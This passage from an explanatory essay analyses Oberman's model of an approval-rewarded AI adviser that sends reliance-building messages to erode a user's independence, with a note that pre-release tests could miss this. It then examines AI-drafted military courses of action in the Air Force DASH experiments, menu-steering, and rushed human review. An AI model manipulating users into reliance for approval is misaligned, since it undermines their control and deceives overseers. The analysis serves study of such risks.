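|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 × 0.100 = 0.095 | 0.2 × 0.900 = 0.180 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.95 × 0.275 = 0.261 | 0.2 × 0.725 = 0.145 | 0.406 |
| 3 | 0.95 × 0.406 = 0.386 | 0.2 × 0.594 = 0.119 | 0.505 |

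After three rounds, she follows the advice half the time. If such messages continued, her reliance would approach 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05), or 80%. If the adviser switched to plain answers after the third round, her reliance would fall to about 48% in the fourth.

An adviser rewarded for the user's approval has a reason to send messages that build reliance. In the model, a plain answer gets the most approval in the current round. A message that builds reliance gets slightly less, but a more reliant user questions later answers less and rates them higher. Whether this later gain in approval outweighs the initial loss depends on how many rounds remain.

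In Oberman's example, a reliance-building message costs 0.1 of approval. If the user starts with no reliance and none of it fades, the message raises her reliance by 0.01, and approval rises by the same 0.01 in every later round. The adviser discounts the future by 5% a round, so approval one round later counts 0.95 as much, two rounds later 0.95² as much, and so on. The gain from sending the message in the first round is:

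- 15-round session: 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097
- 16-round session: 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁵) ≈ 0.102

With 15 rounds, the later gain from a reliance-building message is smaller than the initial loss, so the best policy is to give plain answers throughout. With 16 rounds, the gain is slightly larger than the loss, so the best policy is to start with one such message. A second message would leave only 14 rounds to recover the loss, which is too few, so the adviser gives plain answers from then on.

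The change at 16 rounds is abrupt but tiny, raising the user's reliance to only 1%. But if the session never ends and the other numbers stay the same, Oberman's formulas imply that the adviser should send reliance-building messages for 64 rounds, until the user follows it about 47% of the time, and then stop.

A test before release could therefore find little reliance on an adviser but miss what happens later. Clearing the adviser's influence every 15 rounds would remove the incentive in this example, but a programmer on a long project would lose useful continuity. A firm limit on reliance would restrict how much control she could lose, though the adviser might still have an incentive to reach the limit. Neither remedy would undo harm that has already happened.

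Oberman measures a user's power by what the user can guarantee herself whatever the adviser says. That guarantee can fall even while the advice is good, because the user would be less able to resist if it turned bad. This resembles the difference between a composer's range and how it uses that range. Oberman compares the shrinking guarantee to Bachrach and Baratz's second face of power, but the match is loose because the adviser in the model influences which action the user takes and doesn't have to keep any option from her.

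The tester study offers only weak support for the model. If nothing fades, an η of about 0.024 per prompt would lower the refusal rate from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts. But two figures are too few to test a curve, and these come from different groups of people. Fatigue would also produce a similar fall, even if the assistant did nothing to encourage reliance.

The model is theoretical, and Oberman assumes that reliance raises approval instead of estimating the effect from data. The model leaves out the quality of the advice, so a user's reliance does not fall after the assistant deletes her files. It also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. It does not cover changes in what people want, or skills lost through lack of practice, which clearing the adviser's influence would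 not restore.

The model uses a single number for a person's reliance, though Oberman acknowledges that real trust varies by subject and task. For example, a programmer may approve nearly every command but send back two plans in five.

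## Military planning with AI-drafted courses of action

A military commander may not have time to send back a plan and wait for another, so armed forces have long had rules about what options a staff must offer. US joint planning doctrine calls each option a course of action, an outline of how to carry out a mission, and sets five tests for it. It must be adequate (it would accomplish the mission), feasible (the forces and time exist), acceptable (the result is worth the cost and risk), complete, and distinguishable from the others. Two plans might be distinguishable if they put the main effort in different places, or if one does in sequence what the other does all at once.

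Four of these tests apply to each plan by itself, and the fifth compares it with the other plans on the menu. None compares the menu with all the feasible plans, so a staff's plans could pass all five tests and still not include the one the commander would have liked best.

### Three options, one of them acceptable

Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser from 1969, thought government departments preferred to narrow a president's choice. In passages printed in Time's *Special Section*, he writes that a department forced to offer options will typically put its favourite between "two absurd alternatives". A president who knew nothing could keep his departments happy by always picking the second of three options.

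If a department wants to continue its present policy towards a hostile country, it can list that policy between surrender and all-out war. Any sane president will then continue the policy, because it is the only acceptable option of the three.

A composer can use the device while knowing very little about the president. In the earlier example with ten options, a composer who wanted the option worth 6 chosen and picked its two companions at random would succeed in only 10 of 36 cases, because the other pairs include an option the chooser prefers. Companions that nobody would choose work every time, even with a president who has just taken office.

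Requiring courses of action to be distinguishable does not stop a staff from steering the commander's choice, since it could list its preferred plan alongside surrender and all-out war, which are about as different as two options can be. Those two fail the test of acceptability, but the staff could replace them with plans that are merely slow and expensive, which might pass every test and still be rejected. A better check is to give the menu to several officers with different priorities. If they all choose the same plan, either it is the best or the staff designed the others to be rejected. A second staff working independently could help show which.

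Kissinger also describes a president who defers to his officials' consensus and can only approve or disapprove a single recommendation. If he refuses, he has no other plan ready to carry out. He faces the same problem as the Oregon voter, except that refusing leads to inaction instead of closed schools.

Departments had previously developed a policy and sent it to the White House for approval. Nixon changed this before his inauguration by approving a plan that had Kissinger define the alternatives himself and control the process from start to finish, according to The New York Review of Books. On Vietnam, senior officials had regularly kept the opposing view of the war out of their conversations with the White House, as The Harvard Crimson describes, and Kissinger split the study into a list of options and a list of specific questions about how the war was going. The questions seem to merit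 more attention than the options, because a disagreement about facts can survive in the answers after a staff has removed it from the options, though Kissinger now controlled both lists.

### The Air Force's experiments of 2025

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to see how well software could do some of this staff work. The first, in April, concerned which actions are possible, permissible and desirable in response to something the staff has detected, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. The second concerned matching weapons to targets, and only the third concerned drafting whole courses of action.

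In DASH 2, an Air Force experiment, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build their tools. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams working without it. According to the report, its accuracy was "on par" with people's. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

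DASH 3 again had seven software teams, with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The problems included planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft whose own base was damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives these results:

| DASH 3 | Time to produce courses of action | Share judged viable |
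|---|---|---|
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| AI tools | Under one minute | 97% for the best tool |

The table compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Henley gives no average for the tools and no figure for the best human team, so the gap between a typical tool and a typical team could be much smaller than 49 points. She also does not say how many options there were in DASH 3.

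Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, gave several caveats in an interview for *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The organizers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the 97% tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The people who prepared the data therefore deserve some of the credit for the tool's success. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model.

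The result still has some value, because real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and 48% is a poor score whatever the reason. But it reflects people performing close to their worst and one tool performing at its best.

### Which trial produced the unworkable plans

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports a less favourable remark about DASH 2 by another officer, Major General Robert Claude. He said that the software had produced more courses of action, and faster, but that "they weren't necessarily completely viable". DASH 3 was still under way when he spoke, so his remark doesn't bear on its 97% result.

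This can be true even though the official account of DASH 2 put the software's accuracy on par with people's, because a tool with the same error rate as a person makes many more errors if it produces many more plans. The Department of War mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and says a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. If 70% of plans were valid whether people or software wrote them, a staff that wrote three would produce about one bad plan, and a tool that wrote 90 would produce 27.

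Claude's own numbers were smaller. He said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes.

The errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports Claude's example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. An officer needs some expertise to catch that, whereas anyone would notice a plan that sent tanks on an air mission.

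DASH 3 may not have tested this weakness thoroughly. Henley said its simulation did not fully include weather, so organizers added effects such as closed airfields by hand. Ohlund said weather had not been a primary focus. The jump to 97% could reflect better tools, better-prepared data, an easier standard, or a scenario with fewer of the conditions that had caused trouble before.

Breaking Defense says that the Air Force evaluated the plans but not who the judges were, and Henley does not explain what counted as viable or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. In a follow-up experiment in May 2026, known as MASH, operators used the tools and also served as expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). That arrangement is a good way to improve software quickly, but it is a weaker test of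 the plans' quality than showing unlabelled plans to officers who had no part in making them.

### Why 300 plans may be one option

More than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for one problem and almost 17 hours for all 20. In practice she will read only a few, selected by the software's ranking.

If an officer has time to check three plans, and each has an independent 70% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Having the software write 300 plans instead of three improves those odds only if it is good at choosing which three to put at the top.

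The plans may also be nearly the same. Suppose the problem is to protect the disabled ship, and a tool combines five possible escorts, six routes for them and ten starting times. All 300 resulting plans leave the ship where it is. If the staff could also have had it towed to port, the commander chooses among the 300 plans without ever having decided against towing.

Small differences between plans can still matter. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could approach from several directions, each with its own risks and support needs. Two plans that look alike on a map might expose very different numbers of people to danger, and visibly different plans might have the same result. Distinguishability is therefore best judged by the consequences the commander cares about rather than by how many inputs changed between plans.

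The Department of War says that the final demonstrations in DASH 2 measured speed, quantity and quality, but it does not list variety. After MASH, while the analysis was still going on, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that teaming people with machines could "substantially expand the volume of viable options" (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Those options could still include 300 versions of a plan to escort the same drifting ship. Sorting the plans into categories, as Deng and colleagues did with product ideas, would measure variety better. Using several companies' tools might not help much if they produce similar plans, since different language models often give similar answers.

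### Tools that work in sequence

MASH joined three kinds of software into one process. The first recommends actions the staff could take. The second ranks the capabilities best suited to each action on that list. The third takes the ranked pairs of actions and capabilities and adds the support each pair needs to become a course of action.

An action missing from the first list cannot appear in the third unless a person adds it. If each stage has a 90% chance of keeping the option the commander would have liked best, the chance that it reaches her is 0.9³, or about 73%. Testing the last tool alone would not reveal this loss, even if that tool turned every pair it received into a flawless plan.

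Different companies built the three tools in each simulation, and the government can replace one company's tool with another's, so the companies compete for the contract rather than for the commander's approval. Having two tools do the same job side by side would come closer to the rival proposals that Oregon's voters never had, but it would also produce more plans to read.

Ohlund points out that an air battle manager has no authority to order an action in space or cyberspace, and has to package options for a general who does. He wants computers to do that work, so that the staff can present "the highest quality menu of decisions to the right commander". The general would then choose from options filtered twice, first by the software's ranking and then by the battle manager, who may not know what else was possible if the general asks.

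### The case for the tools

Speed is the advantage the Air Force stresses most, but the software may also give operators a wider range of options. Operators in DASH 3 often forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing when they had to decide, whereas the best tools retained all of it. The airman with no background in electronic warfare was unlikely to think of an option that depended on it, so a tool that proposes one adds to his choices, even if it leaves out something else.

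Operators could also build on the drafts. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. As with coding assistants' plans, someone who has time to change a draft has more control than someone who can only accept or refuse it.

### Where the saved time goes

Suppose a staff has an hour to reach a decision. If people take 19 minutes to draft the options, 41 minutes remain for weighing them. If software drafts them in one minute, 59 remain. But if headquarters responds to the faster drafting by cutting the deadline to five minutes, only four remain. Whether the software gives a commander more or less time to think therefore depends on the deadline.

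In a remark from MASH, Captain Adam Sochia said that a single tasking used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they finished five or six in that time. That is about ten minutes each. His team used the saved time to do more tasks, which may be what a battle requires, but they had no more time to consider each decision than before.

Ohlund distinguishes a human "in the loop", who helps create the decision, from a human "on the loop", who receives recommendations that the computer has already triaged, prioritized and ordered, and who will "just make some final decisions", as he told SIGNAL Media. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who then commanded the squadron that hosted the experiments, told the same outlet that a human will always be the final decision-maker. That assurance leaves open who selects the options the human chooses from.

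The best-known account of hurried review in an actual war concerns a system called Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers could reject a name, but according to the interviews they typically spent about 20 seconds on each before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, and did not have to examine the intelligence behind the system's choice. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

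If the officers' account is accurate, the power to reject a name gave little protection, because 20 seconds is too short to find a reason to reject one. Both sides could be partly right, since the dispute is partly about rules and partly about practice. Records of how long each review took, what the reviewer opened and how often reviewers rejected a name would do much to settle it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argued in 2019 that militaries may need to design AI systems to inform decisions at human speed. Two of its advisers, Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, wrote in 2023 that a faster tempo often adds to the risks for civilians, and that forces sometimes slow down deliberately to reduce them. The military reply is that delay can also lead to deaths, including among civilians whom a quicker decision would have protected. Which argument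 is right depends on the case, since a missile already in flight leaves no time for reflection, while a planned strike on a building may be able to wait.

Options the commander never sees also raise a legal problem. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who can choose between several targets offering a similar military advantage must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. (The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it.) A commander can compare only the targets she knows about. If the software ranks plans by speed and chance of success, the safest plan for civilians may be 40th on the list when she reads only the first three. A tool could always display that plan beside its first choice, but not if an earlier stage had already dropped it.
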